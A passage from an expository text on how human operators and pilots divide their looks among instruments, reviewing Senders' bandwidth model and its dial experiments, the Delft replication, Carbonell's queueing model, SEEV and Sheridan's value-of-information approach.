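The best estimate is 6.4 + 0.8 × (4 − 6.4), or about 4.5 knots, with an error of 1.1. A longer look should be given more weight.

Smallwood used this model to calculate how much information an operator takes in, but didn't use it to time the next look. Elkind's rule can be extended to include the reading error. If the operator's estimate after a look has an error of 0.3σ, the interval after an average reading shortens only from 6.7 seconds to 6.2. After a reading of 1σ, it shortens from 1.3 seconds to 0.7, because the same error matters more near the limit.

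Smallwood (1967), in *Internal Models and the Human Instrument Monitor*, based a general account of the operator on this kind of forecasting. In this account, the operator has an internal model of the environment, uses it to update what he knows, and acts optimally on that knowledge. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, defined an internal model as a more or less accurate representation that people can use instead of fresh input to predict events. For a single dial, the model might consist of the average, σ, the autocorrelation and the latest estimate of the needle's position.

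An operator who acts optimally on a wrong model can still look too late. Smallwood suspected that expectation also affects the reading. He thought that if a dial showed the same value many times and then suddenly jumped, its past values would probably influence what the operator perceived. His simple model of reading error did not include this effect.

### What the operator must know

To apply Elkind's rule, the operator needs the needle's average, its standard deviation, its autocorrelation at every relevant delay, the limit, the last reading and q. She must also be able to judge an interval of a few seconds while reading other dials. To time a look by either of Grignetti's rules, she needs all of this except the standard deviation and q.

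A modest error in σ, which describes how far the needle strays, can do more harm than a large error in α, which describes how fast it moves. Suppose the operator waits 6.7 seconds after an average reading because she believes that α is 10 seconds. If α is really 5 seconds, the chance that the needle is beyond the limit when she looks is 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If she has α right but the true σ is a quarter larger than she thinks, the chance is 3.1 percent.

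The operator can't estimate σ simply from the spread of her own readings, because the rule makes her look more often when the needle is near its limit. The estimate will tend to be too high, which leads to unnecessary looks. To correct it, she would have to give less weight to readings that followed short intervals.

The rule also doesn't account for the needle's direction. If the needle moves smoothly, a reading of 1σ is more urgent when the needle is rising than when it is falling, but Elkind's formula allows the same interval in both cases. An operator who can see the needle moving may therefore have good reason to choose different intervals.

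Senders and colleagues restricted the argument to monitoring. A pilot who corrects the airspeed after each look also changes the σ and autocorrelation that determine when the next look is due.

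## Dial-watching experiments that tested the models

Senders' bandwidth model predicts how often an operator should look at each dial, while the conditional models predict when the operator should next look. The early experiments could test only the predicted rates of looking, because the camera filmed the observers' eyes but did not record the needles' positions at each look.

### Four dials

Senders had five undergraduates watch four dials for an hour a day on 30 days. The bandwidths were those of the four-dial panel described earlier. The students pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a set value in either direction, and a camera among the dials filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. Eisma and colleagues give the line that best fits the results as

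looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W,

with a correlation, r, of 0.98. (An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.) The line gives 0.25 looks a second for the slowest dial and 1.61 for the fastest, compared with the 0.16 and 1.28 that the 2W rule predicts.

These rates probably include Senders' correction for repeated looks. The line gives the fastest dial 52 percent of the looks, but a plain count from the film can't give any dial more than half. On film, two looks at the same dial always have a look somewhere else between them.

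Senders and colleagues later recalled that the students at first looked too often at the slow dials and too rarely at the fast ones, but that this tendency disappeared within about five hours of practice. They also recalled that the students kept getting better at detecting crossings for about 20 hours. The students must have been learning something that average look rates don't measure, perhaps when to look or how to judge a needle near its limit.

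### Six dials

In the 1960s Senders' group repeated the experiment with five high-school students and six dials, in two rows of three. The needles ranged from −50 to +50, and the students pressed a silent switch when one went above +40 or below −40. They practised for an hour a day for ten days before the filming. The researchers promised bonuses for accurate detection but handed them out at random, and never told the students how well they were doing.

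The bandwidths ran from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second and totaled 1.20, the same as on the four-dial panel. The main experiment's results come from three students, because one student's fastest dial failed and the camera ran at the wrong speed for another. They made about 4,000 looks in 33 minutes of film.

| Bandwidth, W | Predicted looks per second, 2W | Looks per second on film | Corrected for repeated looks |
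|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

Even after the correction, the students looked at the slowest dial almost four times as often as the model predicts and at the fastest dial about 14 percent less often. Across this experiment and three variants of it, the fitted line was 0.18 + 0.61W, with an r of 0.99.

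The common comparison of the slope of 0.61 with the earlier 2.44 exaggerates the difference, because the 0.61 describes looks counted on film. The film counts in the table give a similar slope, 0.64, but the corrected rates give 1.34, which is fairer to compare with 2.44. A slope of 2 is also the wrong target for a film count, because the film would have shown a slope of only 1.17 if the students had looked at a rate of exactly 2W and in random order. The students did depart from the model, but by about half as much as the raw slope suggests.

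### Why the slope was shallow

Senders offered three main explanations: forgetting, overload and velocity reading. Forgetting would make observers return early to the slow dials. Under the 2W rule, observers need to look at the slowest dial on this panel only every 17 seconds, but the students looked at it about every 5 seconds.

Overload could then explain some of the neglect of the fast dials, but not all of it. The corrected rates add up to 2.6 looks a second, slightly more than the 2.5 that Senders and colleagues thought possible. But the four-dial panel had the same total bandwidth and produced no such neglect, and across the six-dial experiments the students spent about 5 percent of their time looking away from the dials.

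Reading the needles' velocity would also reduce looks at the fast dials. But Eisma and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the four-dial students, who could also see the needles move, had a steeper slope.

Forgetting fits the difference between the panels best. With equal power and equal limits, look rates should be proportional to bandwidth unless they are also affected by something that doesn't slow down with the needle. Human memory is an obvious candidate, and the four-dial panel relied on it less because its slowest dial was due for a look every six seconds.

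Senders and colleagues also suspected that their signals were easier to predict than truly random ones, because the needles moved with a pendulum-like regularity. To test this, they drove six dials with filtered random noise, at bandwidths from 0.02 to 0.64. The students found these signals "much harder" and hardly ever looked away from the dials. The corrected rates for the two students whose films were analysed have a slope of about 1.5, closer to 2 than before.

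Senders and colleagues took this as strong support for their suspicion, but the slope on film did not rise. It was 0.61, compared with 0.64 in the main experiment. The corrected slope is steeper because the correction is larger for a panel with a 0.64 dial. The model also predicts a shallower film slope for the new panel, 0.96 instead of 1.17, so the two students did come somewhat closer to its prediction. Two people are too few to show whether the signals or the choice of bandwidths made the difference.

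### Linked dials, on–off dials and masked scales

The same students took part in experiments that changed one feature of the panel at a time. In one, the researchers replaced the 0.12 signal with a mixture that had a correlation of 0.9 with the 0.20 signal. An observer who knew this could have estimated one dial's reading from the other's. Only one of the five students noticed the link, and the students spent only about 7 percent less time on the two dials combined than Senders and colleagues expected for independent ones. Pilots might do better, because they know why a bank changes the heading, whereas the link between these dials had no meaning.

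In another experiment, the 0.12 dial showed only whether its signal was inside or outside the limits. The students could no longer see the needle approach a limit, which might have made them look more often, but each reading was also simpler. On average they looked slightly less often, 0.22 times a second, though one student looked 0.41 times a second and another 0.12.

Senders and colleagues also tried to test the bandwidth model's other prediction, that a more exact reading takes a longer look. They covered some of the scales so that only 0, 25 and 50 were marked, and expected the students to need more time to judge whether a needle had passed 40. But the students' looks at these dials were no longer than at the ordinary ones. The researchers suggested that the ordinary scales, with a mark every two units, may have been just as hard to read, and that after two months the students may have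 been tired of watching meaningless dials. They concluded that the effect of accuracy on looking time remained untested. The workload formula depends on that effect, so these experiments support its predictions of how often people look much better than its predictions of how long each look takes.

### The Delft replication

Eisma and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, repeated the six-dial task with 86 university students and published the results in 2018. They used Senders' six bandwidths but showed the dials on a computer screen. Each student watched seven 90-second videos, in a different random order, and pressed the spacebar whenever a needle crossed a dashed line on its dial. An eye tracker recorded eye position 2,000 times a second, compared with 12 film frames a second in the 1960s. The researchers could match every eye position to the positions of the needles at that moment.

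The average look rates closely matched those from the 1960s. The slope was 0.61 for the first video the students watched, the same as Senders had found, and rose to 0.68 by the seventh. These slopes, like the older one, were calculated by counting consecutive looks at the same dial as one look.

The students detected 48 percent of the crossings in their first video and 51 percent in their last. Crossings came about once a second, and a key press counted as a detection if it came within half a second of one. The students used the same key for all six dials, so some presses must have matched a crossing on a dial the student wasn't watching. The true detection rate is therefore probably lower.

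The slowest dial had the lowest score, 31 percent, while each of the others averaged at least 46 percent. The students looked at this dial far more often than the 2W rule prescribes, yet they missed a larger share of its crossings than of any other dial's. The rule is for reconstructing a signal, and a student who has to respond within half a second of a crossing may need to look much more often.

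### Where the dials were

Each of the seven videos arranged the dials differently. The researchers ranked the arrangements by how far the eyes would have to travel to catch every crossing, from level 1, with the two fastest dials in the middle, to level 7, with the two slowest in the middle.

| Effort level | Bandwidth of top middle dial | Slope of look rate against bandwidth | Crossings detected |
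|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 7 (highest) | 0.03 | 0.44 | 48% |

At level 1 the students looked at the fastest dial more than four times as often as at the slowest, but at level 7 only 1.7 times as often. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people avoid long eye movements even when this means looking at a fast dial less often.

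But the slopes don't fall steadily with effort. The shallowest is at level 5, and level 6 is steeper than level 4. The slopes follow the bandwidth of the top middle dial more closely than they follow the effort ranking. Students spent 20 percent of their time looking at that position and less than 9 percent looking at the top right one, so some of the effect may come from a habit of resting the eyes near the centre. Each arrangement also appeared in only one video, with its own needle movements, so the effect of the layout is hard to separate from that of the video. Detection rates for individual dials ranged from 16 to 66 percent.

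The layout of the dials affects the order in which people look at them, which Senders' random model ignores. Donk (1994) compared three possibilities: that each look is independent of the one before, that looks follow a sequence, or that their order depends on the arrangement of the instruments. She found that people made fewer diagonal eye movements than horizontal or vertical ones, and Eisma and colleagues found the same. Senders and colleagues had reported that the random model predicted moves between dials well, but they had varied the dials' positions to balance out the effect of layout, so their averages could not reveal it.

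### What the needle was doing

The Delft recordings also showed that a needle's position and speed affect when people look at it, contrary to the idea that they look at fixed intervals. A student was two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its needle was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Students also looked more at fast-moving needles, whether the needle was approaching the line or leaving it. When the needle of a slow dial happened to move at about 40 degrees a second, students looked at it about as much as at a fast dial.

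Eisma and colleagues called the students conditional samplers. In Elkind's rule, however, the operator uses the last reading to decide when to look next, whereas Eisma and colleagues compared where the students looked with where the needle was at that moment. A student might return early to a needle because she remembers that it was close to the line, as Elkind supposed. She might instead notice its movement in her peripheral vision, or keep watching it because it is about to cross. All three behaviors would produce the same pattern. To tell them apart, researchers would have to relate the length of each gap between looks to the reading just before it.

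### Why untrained people matched trained ones

Senders believed that observers had to learn each dial's bandwidth before his theory would apply to them, and wrote, "No novices need apply." His six-dial students had at least ten hours of practice. The Delft students had 20 seconds with a single dial, and their look rates were almost the same.

The students can't have known the dials' bandwidths in advance. The fast dials were in different places in each video, so what students learned about one position was of little use in the next video. Yet within the first 15 seconds of a video, they were already looking more at the faster dials. They adjusted a little afterwards, but practice had a small effect compared with bandwidth and layout.

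Eisma and colleagues proposed that the students saw the movement in peripheral vision. The fastest needle turned at an average of 43.5 degrees a second and the slowest at 6.2, so anyone whose eyes are drawn to movement will look more at high-bandwidth dials without learning anything about them. Peripheral vision could also take in the whole panel. The farthest dials were about 24 degrees of visual angle apart, and in 1955 Senders, Webb and Baker had found that people could almost perfectly distinguish needle positions that differed by 45 degrees when the dial was 40 degrees from their line of sight. In a pilot test with larger dials, one person managed the Delft task while looking only at the centre of the screen.

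Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this explanation with a gaze-contingent window, which follows the eyes and hides everything outside the area where the person is looking. If people rely on learned bandwidths, they should still be able to divide their looks sensibly without peripheral vision. Participants did not distribute their attention effectively under this condition, according to the summary published with the data, *Supplementary data for the article* (2023). The researchers concluded that salience, a display's power to attract the eye, mattered more in this task than learned expectations.

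Practice may still be useful. In Senders' six-dial experiment, one student's fastest dial failed, and she went on checking it for nine minutes though it had no movement to attract her. Some of those looks probably came from an expectation she had built up over ten hours of watching. People with that much practice might also cope better with a gaze-contingent window.

The distinction matters outside the laboratory because many displays give no useful signal in peripheral vision. An operator can't see movement on a screen hidden behind another or on a panel in the next room, and a column of changing digits may look much the same whether the change is large or small. For these displays, the operator needs to know how fast each source changes. People's look rates matched bandwidth on a panel of moving needles, but that is poor evidence that they learn how fast each source changes. Eisma, Bakay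 and de Winter recommended that designers make critical parts of a display salient. That helps with a needle that jumps, but a sensor that fails by freezing becomes less noticeable unless the designer adds an alarm.

### Value, flashing dials and a delay before each look

In Senders' experiments, every dial mattered equally, and the only drawback of looking at one was the time it took. Fleetwood (2005) changed both conditions in a doctoral dissertation at Rice University. He ran three experiments, in each of which five people wearing head-mounted eye trackers watched four dials. Eisma and colleagues report that he varied how many points people earned for detecting a needle out of bounds, made a dial flash, and imposed a delay whenever someone asked to see a new dial. He also varied how often the needles crossed their limits.

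All of these changes, as well as bandwidth, affected how long people looked at the dials on average. Varying the crossing rate is especially useful because, with equal power and limits, a dial with twice the bandwidth also crosses its limit twice as often. Senders' results therefore can't show whether people respond to the movement or to the number of events they have to catch. The delay adds time to every look, and the experimenter controls how much. Fleetwood's groups were as small as Senders', though, and Eisma and colleagues thought it unclear how far he had replicated the original results.

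### What a straight line can show

The fitted lines show that bandwidth strongly affects average look rates when the dials have equal power, limits and value. The effect appeared in experiments from the 1950s, the 1960s and 2018, which used different equipment and different amounts of practice. Designers can rely on it to predict which of several similar moving dials will get the most looks.

The high correlations are weaker evidence for Senders' theory than they seem. An r close to 1 means that the points lie near a rising line, but that line may not have the predicted slope. The four-dial and six-dial results both have an r of at least 0.98, though one slope is four times the other. With only six points, a high r doesn't even show that the relation is linear. If people looked at each dial at a rate proportional to the square root of its bandwidth, the correlation between look rate and bandwidth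 on the six-dial panel would still be 0.985.

An average rate also leaves out timing. Two observers may each look at a dial 30 times a minute, one mostly when the needle is near its limit and the other at random. They would appear at the same point on the graph, but the first would catch more crossings.

To find out whether people sample optimally, researchers would first have to specify what the observers are trying to achieve. If every detected crossing is worth the same, the best division of looks catches the most crossings in total, so moving a look from one dial to another would gain nothing. Suppose one more look per minute at the slow dial would catch 0.2 more crossings, and one fewer at the fast dial would lose 0.5. The observer should not move a look to the slow dial, even if her detection score there is poor. If crossings on the slow dial were worth three times as many points, the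 same move would gain 0.6 and lose 0.5, so she should make it. The look rates and bandwidths would be the same in both cases, so a line fitted to them could not show whether the observer was sampling optimally.

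## Several instruments competing for attention

Suppose the operator in the chemical plant should check the reactor's temperature every two seconds and the flow of its coolant every three. If each look takes 0.67 seconds, as it did for the pilots of 1949, checking both dials takes only 56 percent of her time, but she still can't keep to both intervals. However she staggers her looks, at least once every six seconds the two dials fall due within half a second of each other, and she has to check one of them late. The bandwidth model and Elkind's rule don't specify which one she should delay, because they set the interval for each dial as if it were alone on the panel.

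### How often two dials are due at once

In their 1966 report, Senders and colleagues suggested treating competition between instruments as a problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, with the dials as customers and the operator as the only clerk. The conditional sampling rules determine when each dial needs to be read, and queueing theory gives the chance that two need to be read at the same time. In their 1969 report, Senders and colleagues assumed that the operator's chance of failing at any moment equals the chance that two or more signals need attention then.

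Say that dial i needs a fraction uᵢ of the operator's time. If the dials fall due independently, the chance that at least two need her at a given moment is

1 − Π(1 − uᵢ) − Σ[uᵢ × Π(1 − uⱼ)],

where the last product runs over all the dials except i. The first product is the chance that no dial is due, and the sum is the chance that exactly one is.

At 0.40 seconds a look, the four dials on Senders' panel require fractions of 0.064, 0.128, 0.256 and 0.512 of the operator's time, which add up to the 96 percent workload calculated earlier. The formula gives a 30 percent chance that no dial is due, 48 percent that exactly one is and 23 percent that two or more are. If all four needles moved at half the speed, the workload would fall to 48 percent and the chance of a conflict would fall by almost three quarters, to 6 percent.

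The true figure for a busy panel is probably higher. The formula does not account for the delays that accumulate when one dial is still waiting to be checked as the next comes due. Dials in a real aircraft also tend to need checking at the same time, since one gust can disturb the height, speed and heading.

However, counting every conflict as a failure is too strict. If the operator checks the storage tank half a second late because they are reading the reactor's temperature, the delay does no harm. To judge how much a conflict matters, the modeller needs to know which reading is delayed and what consequences the delay may have.

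### Carbonell's model

Carbonell's *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (1966) combines these two questions in a model of a jet pilot. Each instrument has a limit, a cost of exceeding that limit, and a probability of having exceeded it since the pilot last looked. The pilot ranks the instruments by cost and probability together and looks at the one with the highest priority. This delays checking the others, and their probabilities keep rising in the meantime.

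Both quantities are necessary because how fast an instrument changes often doesn't match how much harm a deviation would do. As Senders and colleagues noted, a plane's roll changes quickly, but a deviation may do little harm. The fuel level changes very slowly, but an unexpected change could be disastrous. During a landing, the altimeter reading changes quickly and matters a great deal. The harm from a deviation therefore depends on the manoeuvre, and the pilot switches to a new set of weights when the flight enters a new phase.

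Earlier queueing models had simpler priorities. In some, each class of customer had a fixed rank. In Leonard Kleinrock's, a customer's priority grew with waiting time, at a rate that differed between customers, so one customer could overtake another. An instrument's priority also depends on its last reading, as in conditional sampling. Carbonell and his co-authors considered a simplified version in which each priority started at a random level and rose at a constant rate. They expected even this to be very hard to solve with equations, so they simulated the full model.

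### How the risk grows between looks

Elkind's rule assumes that a needle left alone drifts back towards its average. Carbonell thought this was wrong for high-performance aircraft, which do not return to the desired height or speed unless the pilot corrects them. In his model, the forecast therefore stays at the last reading, Y, if the pilot does nothing. If he makes a correction, the deviation shrinks at a rate K, and the forecast after t seconds is

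m = Y × e^(−Kt).

The spread around the forecast has a variance of

σ²(t) = σ₀² × [1 − ρ(t)² + Ht].

The part with the autocorrelation, ρ, is the same as in Elkind's rule. Carbonell added Ht, the divergence term, to represent both the pilot's forgetting and his fear that the plane is steadily drifting. The chance P that the reading is outside its limits, ±L, is the area of the bell curve beyond them. The divergence term makes P approach 1 if the pilot waits long enough, so the infinite intervals that Elkind's rule allows can't occur.

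The total cost of looking at nothing is

Σ CᵢPᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the cost of exceeding the limit on instrument i (as opposed to c, the cost of a look). Looking at one instrument removes its term from the sum. To leave the smallest total, the pilot looks at the instrument with the largest term.

The fraction P/(1 − P) is the odds of an excursion. When P is small, the odds are almost equal to P, so each term is close to an ordinary expected cost, but the odds rise well above P as P grows. Suppose one instrument has a cost of 100 and a 2 percent chance of an excursion, and another has a cost of 1. The second could never come first if the instruments were ranked by expected cost, because its expected cost can't exceed 1 and the first instrument's is already 2. It does come first under the odds rule once its chance of an excursion passes 67 percent. Carbonell wanted this because it makes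 the pilot look at every instrument eventually, but it also means that the rule does not strictly minimise expected cost.

### Three instruments, four choices

Suppose a pilot has to hold heading, airspeed and altitude, and the penalties for exceeding their limits are 2, 2 and 10. For simplicity, assume that every look takes the same time, every reading is exactly on target, and the variance grows in proportion to the time since the last look. After the time of one look, the limit is 2 standard deviations away for heading, 2.5 for airspeed and 4 for altitude.

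The pilot last read the heading one look ago, the airspeed two looks ago and the altitude four looks ago. The spread of the altitude has doubled in that time, so its limit is now 2 standard deviations away. The chance of an excursion is 4.6 percent, or odds of 0.048, and multiplying the odds by the cost of 10 gives 0.48. The table shows this figure for each instrument at four successive choices.

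| Choice | Heading | Airspeed | Altitude | The pilot looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.48 | Altitude |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.00 | Heading |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.05 | Airspeed |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.21 | Heading |

At the first choice, the three risks add up to 0.74. Looking at the altitude reduces the total to 0.26, compared with 0.57 for the airspeed and 0.64 for the heading. At the second choice, the heading and airspeed risks are almost equal. The heading is checked first, and the airspeed risk rises from 0.35 to 0.54 before the airspeed is checked. The cycle repeats after the fourth choice. The heading gets half of all the looks because it is much more likely than the altitude to leave its limits, even though an altitude excursion costs five times as much as a heading excursion.

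The cycle is regular only because every reading is on target. If the first look finds the plane halfway to its altitude limit and the pilot doesn't correct it, the altitude's risk at the third choice is 0.85 instead of 0.05. He therefore looks at the altitude again and puts off checking the airspeed a second time. In Carbonell's early simulations, the pilot looked at almost regular intervals when the divergence term was large. Putting more weight on the last reading made the intervals irregular, as they are in real flights under stress.

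The rule uses only the present risks. It doesn't plan a sequence of looks or account for whether a slightly smaller risk is about to grow much faster. Index rules for many machines address this problem in a more general form.

### Three pilots in a simulator

Senders and colleagues tested the model in a Link flight trainer that they had adjusted to handle more like a modern fighter. Three pilots from the Massachusetts Air National Guard, with 5,200 to 7,000 hours of flying time, practised for five hours and then flew an instrument approach of about nine minutes to Boston's Logan Airport. Electrodes around the eyes recorded where the pilots looked, and a computer stored the instrument readings ten times a second. The Air Force's films had not captured these readings. The eye signals drifted and became unreadable when a pilot talked, so assistants had to correct the recordings by hand.

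The researchers first tried the bandwidth model, which they called the Nyquist model after the engineer Harry Nyquist. They correlated each instrument's share of the total bandwidth with its share of the pilot's looking time. The correlation varied widely between pilots. In level flight and descent, it was between 0.83 and 0.93 for Lieutenant Colonel Memmolo but only 0.11 to 0.26 for Lieutenant Colonel McNamara. On the final approach, it was 0.60 to 0.69 for McNamara but negative in every run for Major Fisher, as low as −0.49.

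Senders and colleagues attributed Fisher's result to how closely he controlled the plane. On final approach, the localizer shows whether a plane is left or right of the runway's centre line, and the glide-path indicator shows whether it is too high or too low. Fisher paid a lot of attention to these instruments, but their combined bandwidth was only 0.018 cycles per second, compared with 0.120 for McNamara. The needles barely moved because Fisher kept correcting the plane's path, so the model wrongly predicted that he would rarely look at them.

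Senders and colleagues argued that a pilot in control responds to what a needle could do if he stopped correcting it. If a pilot supervising an autopilot watches the dials as closely as one flying by hand, automation will reduce his manual work but not the work of monitoring. They predicted that the supervisor would behave more like an ordinary monitor, but they did not test this.

For Carbonell's model they ran seven simulations, three for McNamara and two each for the others. Every 0.4 seconds the program chose an instrument and read its value from the recorded flight. After 240 looks, or 96 seconds of flying, the researchers compared the simulated shares of looks with the pilot's own. These are the percentages for Fisher and Memmolo during a full turn:

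| Instrument | Fisher, observed | Fisher, simulated | Memmolo, observed | Memmolo, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 22.7 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Airspeed | 12.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Altimeter | 14.4 | 15.8 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Pitch and roll | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
| Rate of climb | 14.4 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Across the seven runs, the average difference between a simulated and an observed share ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The final approach gave the worst results, with an average difference of 3.25 points. The simulation best predicted looks at pitch and roll, which the pilots checked most, and was worst for the rate of climb, to which they had assigned very different costs.

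The queueing model also had higher correlations than the Nyquist model. In the five comparisons from the earlier phases of the flight, its correlations ranged from 0.966 to 0.994, while the Nyquist model's ranged from 0.19 to 0.94. The gap was largest for McNamara in level flight and descent, at 0.994 against 0.19.

### What the pilots and the researchers supplied

These figures are less impressive given where the model's inputs came from. The simulation needed five constants for each signal. The researchers calculated the cutoff frequency and the variance from the recorded flights, and based the limit, the cost and the divergence on a questionnaire that the pilots filled in after flying. For each instrument, the pilots stated what deviation they could detect, what deviation would make them act and what deviation would make them panic. They also drew curves to show how their alarm would grow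 if that instrument stopped working.

The researchers then adjusted many of these answers:

- They chose each pilot's limits by trying values between the deviations he had given.
- They had two sets of costs, one from numbers and one from graphs, which did not fully agree. They generally used the numbers but switched to the graphs in a couple of cases where those worked better.
- They multiplied all the divergence constants by a common factor and varied it in trial runs.
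- They changed how they calculated the cutoff frequencies after noticing a pattern in the errors of the first runs.

Two of the changes to the costs especially helped the model fit the data. McNamara had erased his costs for the final approach and written new ones. The new costs gave distorted results, so Senders and colleagues used the old ones, which were still legible under the erasures. Memmolo had marked the rate-of-climb indicator as not applicable in one phase and later gave it a cost. He hardly ever looked at it, and the researchers found that a cost of zero worked best, which is probably why the table has a simulated share of exactly zero. They suggested that thinking too much about a habitual skill can make a pilot's answers less accurate. That may be true, but they decided which answers to trust after seeing which ones matched the data.

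A turn has five observed shares, but only four can vary freely because they add up to 100 percent. The simulation had six signals (pitch and roll are separate in the model) and thus 30 constants. The flight recordings and questionnaires constrained most of these. Even so, the researchers could improve the match considerably by choosing the limits, the costs and the divergence factor, and they did not test the tuned model on new flights. The Nyquist model had no such adjustments, so the comparison between the two was uneven.

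A high correlation is also fairly easy to get when every pilot looks most at pitch and roll. Using Fisher's observed shares in the turn to predict Memmolo's gives a correlation of 0.84, higher than the Nyquist model's 0.73. But the average error is 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the tuned simulation. The simulation therefore captured real differences between the pilots, though partly by using what each pilot had said about his priorities.

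This also limits what the test shows about optimal checking. If a pilot overrates the importance of his heading and looks at it too often, a model that uses his own costs will predict that he does. A good match then shows that his looks are consistent with his priorities, but those priorities may be wrong. Carbonell and his co-authors suggested finding the costs that best reproduce a pilot's looks. A model fitted this way describes that pilot's checking and can't be used to judge it.

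Senders and colleagues thought it was too early to use the model to design cockpits. They had compared only each instrument's share of the pilot's attention over about a minute and a half, and wanted to compare short sequences of looks as well. Short sequences would be a much harder test, because the model mainly predicts which instrument the pilot will look at next.

### From dials to tasks

A supervisor also has to divide time between jobs, such as steering, answering the radio and dealing with a failed pump. Walden and Rouse (1977), in *A queueing model of pilot decision making*, applied queueing theory to a pilot who both controls and monitors the aircraft. They wanted to know how to divide decisions between the pilot and a computer, and ran an experiment to estimate the model's parameters.

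A simple queueing model shows why this division matters. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every 20 seconds on average, and each takes the pilot a random time averaging 10 seconds. He is busy half the time, and a new task waits an average of 10 seconds before he starts on it. If tasks arrive every 12.5 seconds on average instead, he is busy 80 percent of the time and the average wait is 40 seconds. A computer that took over enough tasks to bring him back to 50 percent would reduce his workload by three eighths but the average wait by three quarters. In practice he would also have to check the computer's work, which would add a new task to the queue.

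### SEEV

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues later developed a simpler model, SEEV, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its usual form, the tendency to look at an area A is

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V.

S is how strongly the area attracts the eye, and EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is how often the operator expects something new there, and analysts usually estimate it from bandwidth. V is the importance of the tasks the area serves. The small letters are weights. Analysts often enter ranks for the four quantities and convert the totals into shares of looking time.

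Expectancy and value are the normative part of the model. They correspond to the probability and the cost in Carbonell's rule, and an operator who wanted to keep losses low would consider both. Salience can lead her away from this ideal, since a flashing light attracts her eyes even if it means nothing. Effort can too, if she neglects an important screen because she has to turn her head to see it. But even an ideal operator would make longer eye movements somewhat less often, because they take time from the other instruments and that time is part of c.

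The equation also differs from the normative rule because it adds its terms, whereas the normative rule calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose one display has an expectancy of 3 and a value of 3, and another has an expectancy of 0 and a value of 6. With equal weights, adding gives both displays a score of 6, while multiplying gives 9 and 0. Multiplying makes more sense, because an operator has no reason to keep checking a display that never changes, however important the thing it measures.

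In the best-known tests, models closely matched where people looked. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues (2003) had 12 instrument-rated pilots fly a simulator. A model based on expected value accounted for 94 percent of the variance in where the pilots looked, and for 90 percent in a second experiment. In *Modeling Drivers' Visual Attention Allocation While Interacting With In-Vehicle Technologies*, Horrey, Wickens and Consalus (2006) reported about 95 percent for drivers in a simulator across two experiments.

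The driving study also found an exception to the effect of bandwidth. Drivers looked more at a display inside the car when its information changed faster, but they did not look more at the road when keeping in lane became more demanding. People can steer within a lane using peripheral vision, so a greater need for information does not always lead to more looks. Eye trackers do not record information taken in this way, and a model that predicts only gaze direction does not account for it.

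These fits have some of the same weaknesses as the test of Carbonell's model. They concern average shares of attention, and the analysts decide how much each task is worth. A later version, N-SEEV (the N stands for "noticing"), simulates successive looks to predict how long an operator will take to notice an event such as a warning light, which is closer to what a designer needs to know.

SEEV itself predicts how operators divide their looking time, not how often they look at each instrument. If all of a pilot's looks became twice as long, each instrument could keep its share of that time but be checked half as often. A pilot could therefore match the model and still check every instrument too rarely.

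## Sheridan's value-of-information model

Elkind's rule for timing the next look depends on a tolerated risk, q, that the analyst has to choose. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, derived the interval from a payoff instead. He asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the most from a process, if she resets the controls at each look using the best information she has.

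Suppose the raw material flowing into the chemical plant's reactor varies in temperature, x, and the operator chooses a heater setting, y, to suit it. The payoff, V(x, y), depends on both. She can't control x, and it keeps changing after she looks, so her setting suits the material less and less well. Unlike in check-reading, any reading may be useful here, because it may lead her to change the setting.

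### Watching always, never or at intervals

Sheridan's problem has two extreme strategies, watching continuously and never looking, with looking at intervals between them. To compare them, suppose that the material is either normal or cold, that the heater has two settings, and that the plant earns these payoffs per minute:

| Material | Share of the time | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
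| Normal | 70% | 10 | 6 |
| Cold | 30% | 0 | 8 |

An operator who watches continuously always has the right setting. She earns 10 when the material is normal and 8 when it is cold, an average of 9.4. In general, this strategy earns

Σ p(x) × max_y V(x, y),

where p(x) is the probability of each input and max_y means the payoff from the best setting. An operator who never looks has to choose one setting for everything:

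max_y Σ p(x) × V(x, y).

The low setting earns her an average of 7 and the high setting 6.6, so she leaves the heater low. The difference between 9.4 and 7 is the value of information, 2.4 units a minute. If watching continuously makes her lose more than that in neglected work, she would do better never to look.

Sheridan based his procedure on preposterior analysis, a method from Bayesian decision theory for calculating the value of evidence before seeing it. The operator doesn't know what the next reading will be, but she knows how likely each reading is and what she would do after it. She calculates the payoff of the best response to each possible reading, takes the probability-weighted average, and subtracts the payoff she would expect without looking.

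The same method gives the value of an old reading. Suppose enough time has passed since she looked that material that was normal then has a 15 percent chance of being cold now, and material that was cold has a 65 percent chance of still being cold. The low setting earns an average of 8.5 after a normal reading, and the high setting earns 7.3 after a cold one. The average weighted by how often each reading occurs is 8.14, so the old reading is worth 1.14 units a minute, compared with 2.4 for a fresh one.

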